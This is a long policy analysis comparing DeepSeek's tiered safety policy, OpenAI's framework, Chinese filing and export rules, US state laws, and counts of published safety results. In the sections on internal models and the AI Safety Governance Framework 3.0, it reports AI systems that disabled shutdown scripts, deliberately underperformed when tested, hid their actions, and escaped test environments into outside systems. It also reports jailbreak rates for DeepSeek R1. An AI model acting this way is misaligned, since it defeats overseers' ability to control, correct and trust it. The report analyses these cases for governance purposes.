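### One model under two sets of rules

Suppose DeepSeek trains a model called Cedar and wants to publish its weights. It tests Cedar without filters and scores it out of 100 in each area. Cedar is in L1 for manipulation and loss of control. Both Cedar and the scores below are invented.

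| Risk area | Cedar | Strongest open-weight model | Strongest frontier model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 80 | 64 | 78 | L3 |
| Chemistry and biology | 50 | 55 | 72 | L1 |

DeepSeek has to compare Cedar's cyber score with the company's red line for cyberattacks to decide whether to offer the weights for download. Suppose the red line is a 20% success rate at breaking into a well-defended company network without human help, and Cedar succeeds 14% of the time. The committee must decide whether six percentage points is a sufficient margin. If it decides the margin is too small, DeepSeek keeps the weights private.

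DeepSeek could still offer Cedar on its website, where it can block suspicious requests and ban users. This lowers the remaining risk, so the separate assessment may have a different result. DeepSeek could also train and publish a version with weaker cyber skills.

Now suppose OpenAI had built Cedar. Its staff would start by asking whether Cedar can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, not how it scores against rival models. Cedar gets into one network in seven, so it might well qualify as High. OpenAI could then offer it through an API with filters and monitoring, but would struggle to justify publishing the weights, because people could then run the model without those safeguards. For cyberattacks, the two companies' rules lead to roughly the same result.

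The two companies' rules differ on biology. Suppose a trial finds that novices using Cedar plan the production of a known pathogen much better than novices using the tools of 2021. Under OpenAI's rules, Cedar is High in biology as well, and it needs safeguards against biological misuse before any release. Under DeepSeek's rules, Cedar is still L1 in biology, because someone else has already published a model that scores 55. DeepSeek must run its ordinary safety assessments, which might lead it to stop the release, but L1 doesn't require a red-line analysis or the committee's approval. If Cedar's cyber skills were weaker, DeepSeek could publish its weights.

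This could easily happen with a real model. OpenAI first treated a product as High capability in biology in July 2025. A Chinese model seven months behind the frontier in late 2026 could be more capable than that product and still fall into DeepSeek's lowest tier.

DeepSeek's rules can also be stricter than OpenAI's. Suppose no model is very good at manipulation, but Cedar is as good as the best. DeepSeek would put Cedar in L3 and have to document a margin of safety. OpenAI doesn't track manipulation, so its framework would require nothing for it.

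### What relative thresholds allow

DeepSeek's tiers are set relative to rival models, so an unchanged model can move to a different tier when its rivals' scores change. The example below uses Cedar's cyber score of 80 again, with invented scores for its rivals on three dates.

| Date | Strongest open-weight model | Strongest frontier model | Cedar's tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 64 | 78 | L3 |
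| June 2027 | 70 | 92 | L2 |
| December 2027 | 84 | 97 | L1 |

By June a US company has released a better closed model, so DeepSeek no longer has to meet the special L3 condition on the margin of safety. By December another developer has published stronger weights, so the red-line analysis is no longer required either, even though Cedar can do the same damage on all three dates.

There is a serious argument for this approach. If an equally dangerous model is already free to download, an attacker will use that one, so the marginal risk of DeepSeek releasing its own is small. A fixed threshold can also force a careful company to withhold a model long after doing so has stopped protecting the public.

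But the argument holds only if the first release was safe, or at least if its harm has already been done. If another developer publishes dangerous weights by mistake, a relative threshold makes that level of danger the new standard for later developers. A second model may also be cheaper to run or easier to modify, so more people could use the same ability. DeepSeek could even raise the threshold through its own releases, because a model it publishes under L2 may become the strongest open-weight model, and a slightly weaker successor would then count as L1.

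The red lines are supposed to prevent this. If DeepSeek keeps them fixed, the tiers only determine how closely it examines a model, and a model in L2 or L3 must still stay below an absolute limit. That protection is weakest in L1, and would be stronger if DeepSeek ran a red-line analysis on every open-weight model, regardless of what its rivals had released.

For now, the L3 rule may rarely apply, because a model that trails the frontier in every risk area never reaches L3. Cyberattacks are the area where a Chinese model is most likely to reach it, because Chinese models are strong at agentic coding.

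DeepSeek also has to measure the frontier, which is hard from outside. Closed US models often refuse to help with cyberattacks, so a rival model may score 60 on a test when its real ability is 80. DeepSeek's own model would then look stronger by comparison and land in a higher tier, which errs on the side of caution. Scores published by the rival's developer might avoid the problem, but only if the developer used the same test.

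#### US companies adjust to competitors too

US frameworks are less absolute than their thresholds suggest. OpenAI compares models against a fixed 2021 baseline, so better models from rivals do not change whether a model counts as High. But OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires for a High model if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also undertakes to stay more protective than the other developer.

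Google DeepMind warns that some of its measures do little good unless other developers also adopt them, and that its own adoption may depend on theirs. In February 2026, Anthropic similarly tied any pause to its lead over competitors. Meta's February 2025 framework went further by reserving its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. This threshold is effectively relative, because a Meta model doesn't meet it if another available model enables the same scenario.

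Both companies' requirements can change in response to rivals, so calling the American approach absolute and the Chinese one relative oversimplifies the difference. They differ more in how the change happens. DeepSeek's requirements fall automatically when a rival releases a stronger model, and the company doesn't have to announce it. OpenAI has to decide to make the change and acknowledge it publicly, which gives critics a chance to object.

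### The other Chinese developers

DeepSeek appears to be the only main Chinese developer with such a policy. Z.AI had apparently still not published its promised framework by mid-2026, and no comparable document has surfaced from Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot or MiniMax. Liu compared DeepSeek's policy with recent steps by OpenAI and Anthropic and named no Chinese equivalent. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* mentioned Alibaba and Tencent, but for releasing models with reduced cyber capabilities, which a company can do without publishing any rules.

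This is weak evidence about what happens inside those companies, since any of them could have internal rules it has never published. But only one Chinese company has so far published a document that can be used to compare procedures across the two countries, and it did so two and a half years after Seoul.

### How outsiders grade the frameworks

The existence of a framework is little evidence of its quality. SaferAI, a French non-profit that studies risk management, published the most detailed scoring in December 2025. Its paper, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, grades 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, taken largely from industries where failures can kill people. The criteria fall into four groups, covering how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs the process.

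The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, with Anthropic highest and OpenAI second at 33%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still score only 52%. Most of the companies had not set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate, specified the capability at which they would pause development, or searched systematically for dangers nobody had thought of yet.

An aircraft maker may have to show that a catastrophic failure will happen less than once in a billion flight hours. An AI company more often promises to keep risk "acceptable" and decides later what that means. SaferAI's method scores such wording low, even if the company's staff are excellent, because outsiders can't use the wording to check whether the company has kept its promise.

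The scoring measures what companies have written, so a company could raise its score by writing better rules and then ignoring them. The percentages also depend on how the researchers weighted the criteria, and the two-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means very little. The scores predate Anthropic's version 3.0, which would probably lose points for dropping the pause and gain some for the Risk Reports.

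SaferAI's headings also offer a rough way to assess DeepSeek's policy. The policy would earn credit for naming four risk areas, for testing downloadable models without filters, and for giving a committee the power to block a release. It would do badly on analysis, because DeepSeek has not published a number or a clear description for any red line. Its marks for governance would be mixed, since the committee includes product and operations staff and calls in outsiders only when it chooses. Most of these faults also appear in the US frameworks, the best of which earned about a third of the available marks.

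## Comparing what the law requires in each country

A company can't change legal requirements on its own, whereas it can rewrite its own framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026. In China, regulators check AI services for forbidden or harmful content, among other things, before the public can use them, and content is their main concern. California requires large developers to publish and follow rules on catastrophic risk, as does New York from January 2027, but neither state requires its approval before a release.

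### Filing a public AI service in China

China's main law on chatbots and similar services is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued in 2023. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Measures apply to services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. The provider must register the model and pass a security assessment before launch. It must show that the model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, respects people's rights and is reasonably transparent and reliable.

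A national standard from April 2025, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out the tests. The company first compiles documents showing that its training data was compliant, that its data labellers followed the rules, and that it has a plan for monitoring the service. The model must then pass an assessment against the regulator's list of 31 risks, which include discrimination and unreliable answers as well as political content. The standard is officially a recommendation, but the filing process relies on it, so a company can't easily ignore it.

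The 31 risks do not include helping someone make a biological weapon, but a February 2024 draft of the requirements told providers to pay attention to long-term risks such as AI that copies itself, writes malware or makes biological or chemical weapons. Zhang and colleagues now propose adding tests for catastrophic risks, because a company can complete the current process without running any.

The process can still delay a product's release. According to The Tribune's version of *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months in 2023 while the CAC finished writing the rules.

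The duty to file depends on offering a service to the public, so it doesn't apply to a model that only the developer's staff use. If a company downloads an open-weight model and runs it as a public chatbot in China, that company is the provider and has to file. It is less clear whether the original developer must file just for putting the weights online. Zhang and colleagues cite a *Science* article, with co-authors from DeepSeek and Alibaba, that describes exemptions for open source as a main feature of Chinese regulation. The question matters less for developers that also run their own public chatbots, since they have to file those anyway.

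The gap for internal models is more serious. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. A Chinese developer could have the same accident with a model it had never filed. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems.

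### New rules for agents

An AI agent carries out tasks on its own, such as sending emails or running programs. Early in 2026, an open-source agent called OpenClaw spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments. Central regulators then restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies, according to Zhang and colleagues. China's national cyber emergency team warned that OpenClaw might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data.

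In May, China's economic planning agency, its industry ministry and the CAC issued a joint policy on agents. According to The Tribune, it names "operational loss of control" as a risk and requires developers to get better at detecting, stopping and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Under the policy, users should know which decisions an agent makes by itself and have the final say.

The policy also sets different rules for agents depending on the sector. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* reported that high-risk sectors such as healthcare and public safety will face mandatory standards, government filing and product recalls, while companies in low-risk sectors will regulate themselves. It also reported a target of 70% adoption of agents across major industries by 2027. The government wants agents to spread quickly, and sees safety rules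 partly as a way to achieve this.

City News Service calls the policy a set of regulations, while Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls it implementation guidelines. The second description seems more accurate, because much of the policy relies on standards and filing systems that the government still has to create.

In July, China's standards administration approved a plan for one of those standards, a mandatory national standard on the basic safety of agents, as the trade newspaper People's Posts and Telecommunications News (2026) reported. The CAC is in charge of it, and China Mobile is leading the drafting with an electronics standards institute and the national cyber emergency team. They intend to turn broad red lines into requirements that a laboratory can test, covering dangers such as leaked information, uncontrolled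 permissions, misused tools and agents that stop doing what the user wanted. Regulators could then use the standard to decide which products may enter the market.

The standard will cover agent products and services offered to the public. That would include a public agent built on downloaded model weights, but probably not the weights themselves or an agent that a developer uses only for its own research.

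| Chinese measure | Status | Open-weight releases | Models used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing and security assessment | In force | Applies to anyone who runs the model as a public service; unclear for publication alone | Does not apply |
| May 2026 policy on agents | Issued, but much of it needs further rules | No separate rule reported; relevant to agents built on the model | No separate rule reported |
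| Mandatory agent standard | Still in draft | Would cover public agents built on the model | Would probably not apply |

### Three versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework

China's AI Safety Governance Framework covers many of the same dangers as the US company frameworks, but no company has to follow any of its three versions. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published version 1.0 in September 2024 and has updated it every September since. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported that the committee prepared version 3.0 with research institutes and companies, under the CAC's guidance.

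The framework's warnings about loss of control have become more concrete. Version 1.0 treated power-seeking AI as a future possibility. Version 2.0 added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) goes further by describing behaviour that the industry has already reported. Some models rewrote or disabled the script meant to shut them down. Others noticed that they were in a test and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done. Some broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to get a better score. The new version also warns that AI is beginning to improve itself, perhaps faster than people can predict or control, and calls for research into shared rules for catastrophic risks. An appendix covers managing the risks of agents.

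Version 1.0 covered the risk that AI could help people misuse biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons. Version 2.0 included a warning about losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. According to Zhang and colleagues, Carnegie's analysis interprets this warning as official recognition that models inevitably absorb such knowledge during training. Data filtering is intended to keep that knowledge out of models.

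Version 3.0's detailed section on cyberattacks warns that an attacker could run a complex operation by giving a model instructions in ordinary language, or build cyber weapons that act on their own. It also considers an agent that starts an attack nobody asked for in order to finish a legitimate task. In a serious case, that could cause widespread damage without warning.

Concern about open models has also grown. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, identified the abuse of open-source models as a growing worry in version 2.0. Version 3.0 explains that users can remove or weaken an open model's protections, and that the developer cannot repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because the company designs their safeguards alone and outsiders find them hard to check. Both criticisms are fair, but presenting both also benefits China's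 AI industry, which releases most of its best models openly.

The framework is strong evidence that Chinese officials and their advisers worry about many of the same dangers as US developers. It can't show that Chinese companies act on those worries, because a company could ignore all three versions without breaking any law. But guidance in China sometimes becomes binding later, and the agent standard may be the first to make parts of this framework binding.

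### The draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control list, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban the export of six AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17.

According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, the ban would cover AI that is highly successful at writing and running malicious code, evading cyber defences, escaping from test environments or copying itself. In a statement on ITHome, the commerce ministry said such tools could be used against critical infrastructure, defence and core government systems. But the ban would also cover models trained on China's most sensitive data, and even some highly accurate tools for detecting deepfakes that cross China's borders.

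The licence requirement would apply to the core technology of leading models, including their weights, source code and training methods. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model only has to meet one of three conditions:

| Condition | Chinese models that meet it |
|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ calculations in training | None released by 20 October; the largest used about a fifth as many |
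| At least 2 trillion parameters (individual weights) | Four, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max |
| A place in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety | Depends on which rankings the ministries use |

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) gives a narrower reading, in which the size and ranking conditions apply only to models trained on "important data". Colville and the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) agree with ChinaTalk that sensitive training data is a separate reason for control.

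Oddly, the third condition means a model could need a licence for scoring well on safety. This makes more sense if the aim is partly to protect valuable technology, and ChinaTalk classes the controls on leading models as mainly about intellectual property. The ban on offensive cyber tools is much more clearly connected to safety.

The draft also has large exceptions. Foreign customers could still use a restricted model through an API, an app or a website, because the technology would stay in China. The draft would not cover weights and research that are already public. A company that wanted to publish new weights would need a licence, but the ministry promises to grant it automatically in most open-source cases. ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

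These export controls don't require developers to test for dangerous abilities, and they don't protect users inside China. They apply only when technology leaves the country, so a company could keep a cyber tool in China without breaking them, even if exporting it is banned.

#### Where the controls stand

The bans and licences were still a proposal on 17 November, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal. Ding and Anderson, writing for Bloomberg the same month, also described the export ban as a plan. But one part, in force since 16 October, requires companies to register with the commerce ministry before they export any of the 40 technologies. This also applies to exports that were already under way.

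DeepSeek and MiniMax have reportedly completed this process. On 22 October a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV posted that both companies had registered and completed the procedures for publishing models and authorising their use abroad. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) and Reuters' *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* both described this as approval. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' request for comment.

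Open-sourcing seems to have involved a government procedure, which gives Beijing a chance to look at a release before it happens. But "approval" may be too strong a word for this procedure. The law firm stresses that registering an export is different from getting a licence, and the new licences didn't exist yet. The account also includes no claim that anyone had tested the models for dangerous abilities.

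### What US law requires

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, so the main duties come from the states. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires every large frontier developer to publish and follow a frontier safety framework that describes its tests, thresholds and safeguards. The risks the law names include cyberattacks, models that escape their developer's control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

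SB 53 gives legal force to documents that companies used to publish voluntarily. But companies still set their own thresholds, so a company can reduce its obligations by promising less. The maximum fine is $1 million, a small sum for a company the size of OpenAI.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is nearly identical but has higher fines, up to $3 million for repeated violations. A December 2025 executive order challenged state AI laws, but Zhang and colleagues argue that overriding them would generally take an act of Congress.

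These laws apply to the developer rather than to a public service, so a developer that publishes a model's weights must still manage the model's risks. SB 53 also requires the framework to cover risks from models that the company uses only internally, which Chinese filing does not require.

SB 53 may not apply to any Chinese developer yet. ChinaTalk notes that the law uses the same threshold as the Chinese export draft, 10²⁶ training calculations, and no released Chinese model appears to have reached it.

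Illinois has added an audit law. At the national level, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so a company that broke it would face no legal penalty.

| Duty | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
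| Test before release | Required for public services, against 31 risks; no test for help with weapons | California and New York: the developer must follow the testing plan in its own framework |
| Publish a framework | Not required | Required in California, and in New York from January 2027 |
| Report incidents | Required; separate non-binding guidelines sort incidents into four levels of severity | California: within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York: within 72 hours |
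| Outside audit | The state assesses public services; no independent audit of a developer's safety framework | Illinois has an audit law; the White House accord is voluntary; no general audit duty in California or New York |

Suppose a new model avoids every banned political topic but gives a novice excellent instructions for growing a dangerous virus. It could pass the Chinese assessment, because none of the 31 risks covers that ability. In California, the developer would have to follow its own published rules on biological weapons, but it could still release the model if those rules were weak.

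The Chinese system is harder to avoid, since a company can't legally launch a public service without going through it. US state law targets catastrophic risks more directly but leaves most decisions to the company. Neither system requires a developer to prove to a regulator that a model is safe from misuse in biology before releasing it.

### A proposal to use China's emergency system

Zhang and colleagues propose closing part of this gap with a system China already has. The country's Emergency Response Law divides disaster management into four phases. Officials first try to prevent disasters and prepare for them, then watch for warning signs, then respond and rescue people when a disaster happens, and finally rebuild. In February 2025, the government's National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That September, TC260 published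 guidelines that apply the four phases to generative AI.

The researchers compare their proposal to building codes that prevent fires, as opposed to fire escapes. A company would prepare by deciding in advance, in a frontier safety framework, what to do if a model became dangerous. Regular tests would give early warning of the danger.

The CAC could enforce this through the existing filing process. At present, a company submits documents and its model undergoes the 31-risk assessment. Under the proposal, the company would also have to submit a safety framework and pass tests for catastrophic risks before registering the model. The framework would have to include several thresholds above the model's current abilities, so that the company had a plan ready for its next model. Regulators could use the tests that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed. They could set the thresholds themselves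 or let companies choose them, as California does.

For the later phases, the researchers suggest that companies restrict access to a dangerous model, report the incident, investigate without assigning blame, and rehearse for the next incident.

This would be a fairly small change to the paperwork, and the February 2024 draft shows that Chinese regulators have considered some of the same risks before. It would also help prevent developers from abandoning their commitments, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause. The researchers use that case to argue that voluntary frameworks need support from the law.

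However, the proposal depends on tests that can find the danger and on thresholds set at the right level. The researchers accept that a framework may do little against a threat nobody has predicted. They also warn that companies that test themselves may hide bad results, and that a government may write rigid rules that don't keep up with the technology.

The filing process is another obstacle because it applies to public services, so a model that escaped during internal testing could cause an emergency before its developer had filed anything. Fixing this would require a duty that starts during development, and a new law would be a firmer basis for that duty than a change to the standard. China has talked about a broader AI law for years. In August 2026, Sun Xiaobo, a senior foreign ministry official, said at the United Nations that the country was speeding up its research into one, according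 to The Straits Times' version of *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

Zhang and colleagues also see a global convergence on frontier safety frameworks. That fairly describes the EU and the two US states, but it is premature for China. Chinese law doesn't require these frameworks, and among the main Chinese developers only DeepSeek appears to have published one.

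## Counting the safety results published with each model

No Chinese law requires developers to publish their safety tests, so outsiders can mostly read only what each company chooses to release. In October 2026, SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reported that it had reviewed 857 models released by nine Chinese developers since 2021 and found published safety results for only 31 of them, or 3.6%.

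### What SemiAnalysis counted

The firm covered Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun up to 15 September 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. For each release, its researchers recorded the date, the licence and whether the weights were available. They then searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for safety results, according to the Arabic news site Arab48 (2026).

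A document counted as a disclosure only if it gave a number or a substantive finding about a named model. The finding could concern harmful or toxic output, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities, or resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. A statement that a company had red-teamed its model did not count by itself, but a statement that the model had refused 94 of 100 requests for malware would have.

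| Group | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety result for a named model, at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Safety result for a named model, after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |
| In none of these groups | 13 | 1.5% |

Reuters does not explain the 13 releases in the last row, which are simply what remains after subtracting the others.

The timing of safety results matters most for open-weight models, because a developer can't recall the weights if a later test goes badly. Only nine of the 857 releases had a safety result that someone could have read before deciding whether to use the model.

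Many of the 31 results may be unrelated to catastrophic risks, since a toxicity score was enough to qualify. SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering all three of cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control. This finding is more useful than the 3.6% figure because it concerns the most capable models and the dangers that US frameworks are written to address.

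### Counting only the flagships

The 857 releases include 116 research models, which few people outside a laboratory would use. Leaving them out would raise the share to only 4.2%, even if all 31 results belonged to the 741 product models.

Small variants make a much bigger difference. A developer often releases a main model with several smaller versions, and SemiAnalysis did not count the main model's results toward the smaller ones. If a company releases a model in ten sizes and publishes a full set of tests for only the largest, it scores 10%. That rule is defensible because a smaller version may refuse less reliably than the one the company tested. But most readers who hear "3.6%" probably think of well-known models, for which the share could be much higher.

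The reported count does not include the number of flagship models, so the figures below are invented to show how much the share could change.

| Flagships among the 857 (invented) | Flagships with a published result (invented) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 10% |
| 60 | 20 | 33% |
| 120 | 20 | 17% |

Chinese developers have launched most of their flagship models without a published safety result, however generously "flagship" is defined. Only nine models from the nine companies had a result by launch. Even if all nine were flagships, they would make up half of the total only if the companies had released just 18 flagships between them, an average of two each in almost six years. DeepSeek alone has released R1, V3.2 and V4 Pro since the start of 2025.

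The share is also lower because the count begins in 2021, three years before the Seoul Commitments, when developers had made no joint promise to report anything. A separate count for 2026 would show better than a single total for 2021 to 2026 whether Chinese practice is changing.

SemiAnalysis itself warned against ranking the companies by these shares, because each company names and numbers its versions differently. A company that gives every model size its own name will have more releases, and so a lower share, than one that publishes the same files under a single name.

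### No equivalent count for US developers

SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for the United States, so its count can't show that US developers publish more. Reuters added that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports or system cards for some of their major launches, which could mean nearly all of them or barely half.

A US company would also look worse under these rules than its reputation suggests. Suppose a company has released 60 models, most of them small or specialised, and has published long system cards only for its four flagships. It would score 6.7%. The right comparison for 3.6% is therefore a US figure calculated by the same rules, which could be quite low.

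### Tests that companies keep private

SemiAnalysis measured what an outsider can check. According to Arab48, the firm stressed that someone may have run a test even if the documents it searched contained no result.

Chinese developers run unpublished tests, which the internet regulator requires before a public launch. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes a safety assessment report of more than 100 pages for each filing, and cites a Wall Street Journal account of test banks with 20,000 to 70,000 questions. The questions test whether a model refuses what it should and still answers ordinary requests. So the regulator may hold extensive results for a flagship that appears among the 813.

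That file probably contains little about weapons, though. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said that companies spend the overwhelming majority of their compliance time on political and social content. Publishing the filings would greatly raise the SemiAnalysis share but might add almost no information about cyberattacks or biology.

State-backed testing is also hard for outsiders to see, because the think tank CAICT leaves company names out of most of its results. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT evaluated 15 models in July 2025: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated nine of the 15 medium risk and three low risk. A customer choosing between Qwen and DeepSeek can learn from these ratings that a typical Chinese model carries some risk, but not which of the two carries more.

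None of this rules out private tests for dangerous capabilities. DeepSeek's December policy describes such tests, and other companies may run them too. But any developer that keeps its results private, whether Chinese or American, is asking outsiders to trust it.

### The latest flagships

Comparing individual launches avoids the problem of small variants. The table shows whether five developers from each country had published results on cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control when they launched their latest flagship models. "Not found" means a search found no published results. "Not checked" means the comparison does not cover that launch, so the entry counts neither for nor against the company.

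| Developer | Results public at launch of latest flagship | Other evidence on these risks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (V4 Pro 0813) | Not found in any of the three areas | Outside assessment 15 weeks later |
| Moonshot (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | Cyberattacks: yes. Biological risks and loss of control: not found | None found |
| Alibaba | Not checked | No frontier text model with tests in all three areas by 15 September 2026 |
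| Tencent | Not checked | As for Alibaba, though it has promised a safety report for its Hy4 model |
| Z.AI | Not checked | As for Alibaba |
| OpenAI | Not checked | System card for ChatGPT Agent (2025) covers cyber, biological and autonomy tests |
| Anthropic | Not checked | System cards for 2025 products cover catastrophic risks, autonomy and misuse |
| Google | Not checked | As for Anthropic |
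| Meta | Not checked | A published safety framework |
| xAI | Not checked | As for Meta |

The entries on US system cards come from *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used AI agents. The entries show that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were regularly publishing results on these risks by the end of 2025, but not whether each company continued to do so with its newest model.

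ChatGPT Agent is a fair match for DeepSeek's flagship, even though it is a year older. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag in April 2026 puts V4 Pro roughly where US models stood in August 2025. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 with a system card that reported on all three kinds of risk. DeepSeek had therefore reached about the same level of ability by the time it released the August version of V4 Pro. Being behind the frontier does not explain why DeepSeek published no such results at launch, though having a smaller staff might.

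#### Moonshot's cyber result

Moonshot came closer to US practice in October, when it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro with a score from its own cyber benchmark, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws in a controlled environment. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, while a similar version without the company's risk-reduction measures scored 90.5%. The measures thus doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19.0%.

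This result would easily meet SemiAnalysis's definition, since it is a number for a dangerous capability in a named model, published on launch day, but it came five weeks too late to be counted. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November, so outsiders had up to 11 days to read the result before anyone could download the model.

Moonshot's announcement of K3.1 Pro contains less safety information than a US system card. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes it as a launch post rather than a technical report, with one section on the model's ability to write exploits among a long list of benchmark gains. The 81.0% score comes from an internal benchmark, so it can't be used to compare K3.1 Pro with a GPT or Claude model. K3.1 Pro scored higher than its predecessor, but nobody outside Moonshot had verified the score when the company announced it.

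Even so, Moonshot published the 81.0% figure, which makes its product look more dangerous than publishing nothing would have. A company that only wanted good publicity could have left that figure out and reported only the percentage reduction.

### DeepSeek from R1 to V4 Pro

DeepSeek published unflattering results earlier than Moonshot. Its 2025 paper in *Nature* included a safety evaluation of R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous that January. The evaluation compared R1 with rival models, including US ones, and covered R1 with and without controls outside the model.

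Without those controls, DeepSeek's jailbreak rate was up to three times that of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to figures from the company's technical papers cited in *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* in Lingua Sinica, the China Media Project's newsletter. DeepSeek said that it had dealt with the problem through a "risk control system".

For an open-weight model, the two results apply to different groups of users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rival models comply with 20 of 100 disguised requests for dangerous help, R1 alone complies with 60, and R1 with the risk control system complies with five. Someone using DeepSeek's website gets R1 with the risk control system and could reasonably call it the safest of these models. Anyone who downloads the weights gets R1 alone, with its 60 failures, unless they build a similar system.

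A company that published only the result with its controls switched on would therefore mislead anyone who planned to run the model on their own computers. DeepSeek published results with and without those controls, which is good practice. The protection on its website may be weaker than the company claimed. The China Media Project reported that it easily jailbroke R1 there, though its test was informal.

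R1's evaluation mostly measures whether the model refuses harmful requests, not how much harm it could do. A model that refuses every request for help making a pathogen may still be able to provide that help, and anyone who downloads the model can remove the refusals with further training. Jailbreak rates therefore can't replace a dangerous-capability evaluation.

#### Later models

DeepSeek did not keep up the practice with V3.2, released in late 2025. *The problem with DeepSeek*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, found no mention of pre-release safety tests in the model's system card. The article acknowledged that DeepSeek might have run tests without publishing them. It called skipping them "extremely irresponsible", because US companies had by then warned that their own models were close to helping novices make biological weapons. By DeepSeek's account, V3.2 was only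 slightly behind those models, and anyone could download it.

For V4 Pro 0813, the August 2026 version, DeepSeek instead paid an outside consultancy, Concordia AI, to test the model. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) appeared on 26 November. Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and the two had agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. These terms remove the most obvious ways for a customer to influence a report, although a consultancy that hopes for more work still has some reason to be lenient.

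Concordia AI found that V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the leading closed and open models in all five areas it tested, according to Techkoll's *Deepseek lät externt bolag testa om flaggskeppet V4 Pro kan undkomma mänsklig* (2026). Techkoll is a Swedish site whose articles are written by AI and reviewed by editors, so its summary is weaker evidence than the assessment itself. If the summary is right, V4 Pro would probably fall into L1, the lowest tier of the policy DeepSeek published a week later, at least where the policy's four areas overlap with the five that Concordia AI tested.

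However, the assessment came late. On 8 November iFeng reported that DeepSeek had begun limited testing of a successor, V4.1 Pro, and appeared to have already switched some users to it. One software developer ran 50 private tasks on both versions. The older version completed 24 and V4.1 Pro completed 32. The test was small and measured general ability rather than danger. But some DeepSeek customers may already have been using a more capable model that Concordia AI's findings did not cover by the time those findings came out.

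DeepSeek has also put a technical report for V4.1 on its Hugging Face page for the smaller Flash model. Under SemiAnalysis's rules, a technical report counts only if it contains a specific safety result. Other groups can supply some of the missing results without DeepSeek's help. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the Beijing group Fangcun AI tested V4.1 Flash through the public API.

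DeepSeek published its own refusal results for R1, apparently nothing for V3.2, and an outside assessment for V4 Pro more than three months after release, so its record doesn't show steady improvement. The V4 Pro assessment comes closest to what US developers publish, and the next one would be much more useful if DeepSeek commissioned it before launch.

### How two indexes score a missing document

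When no document can be found, an index that compares companies can either leave the entry blank or count the absence as a failure. This choice affects Chinese developers heavily because they publish less.

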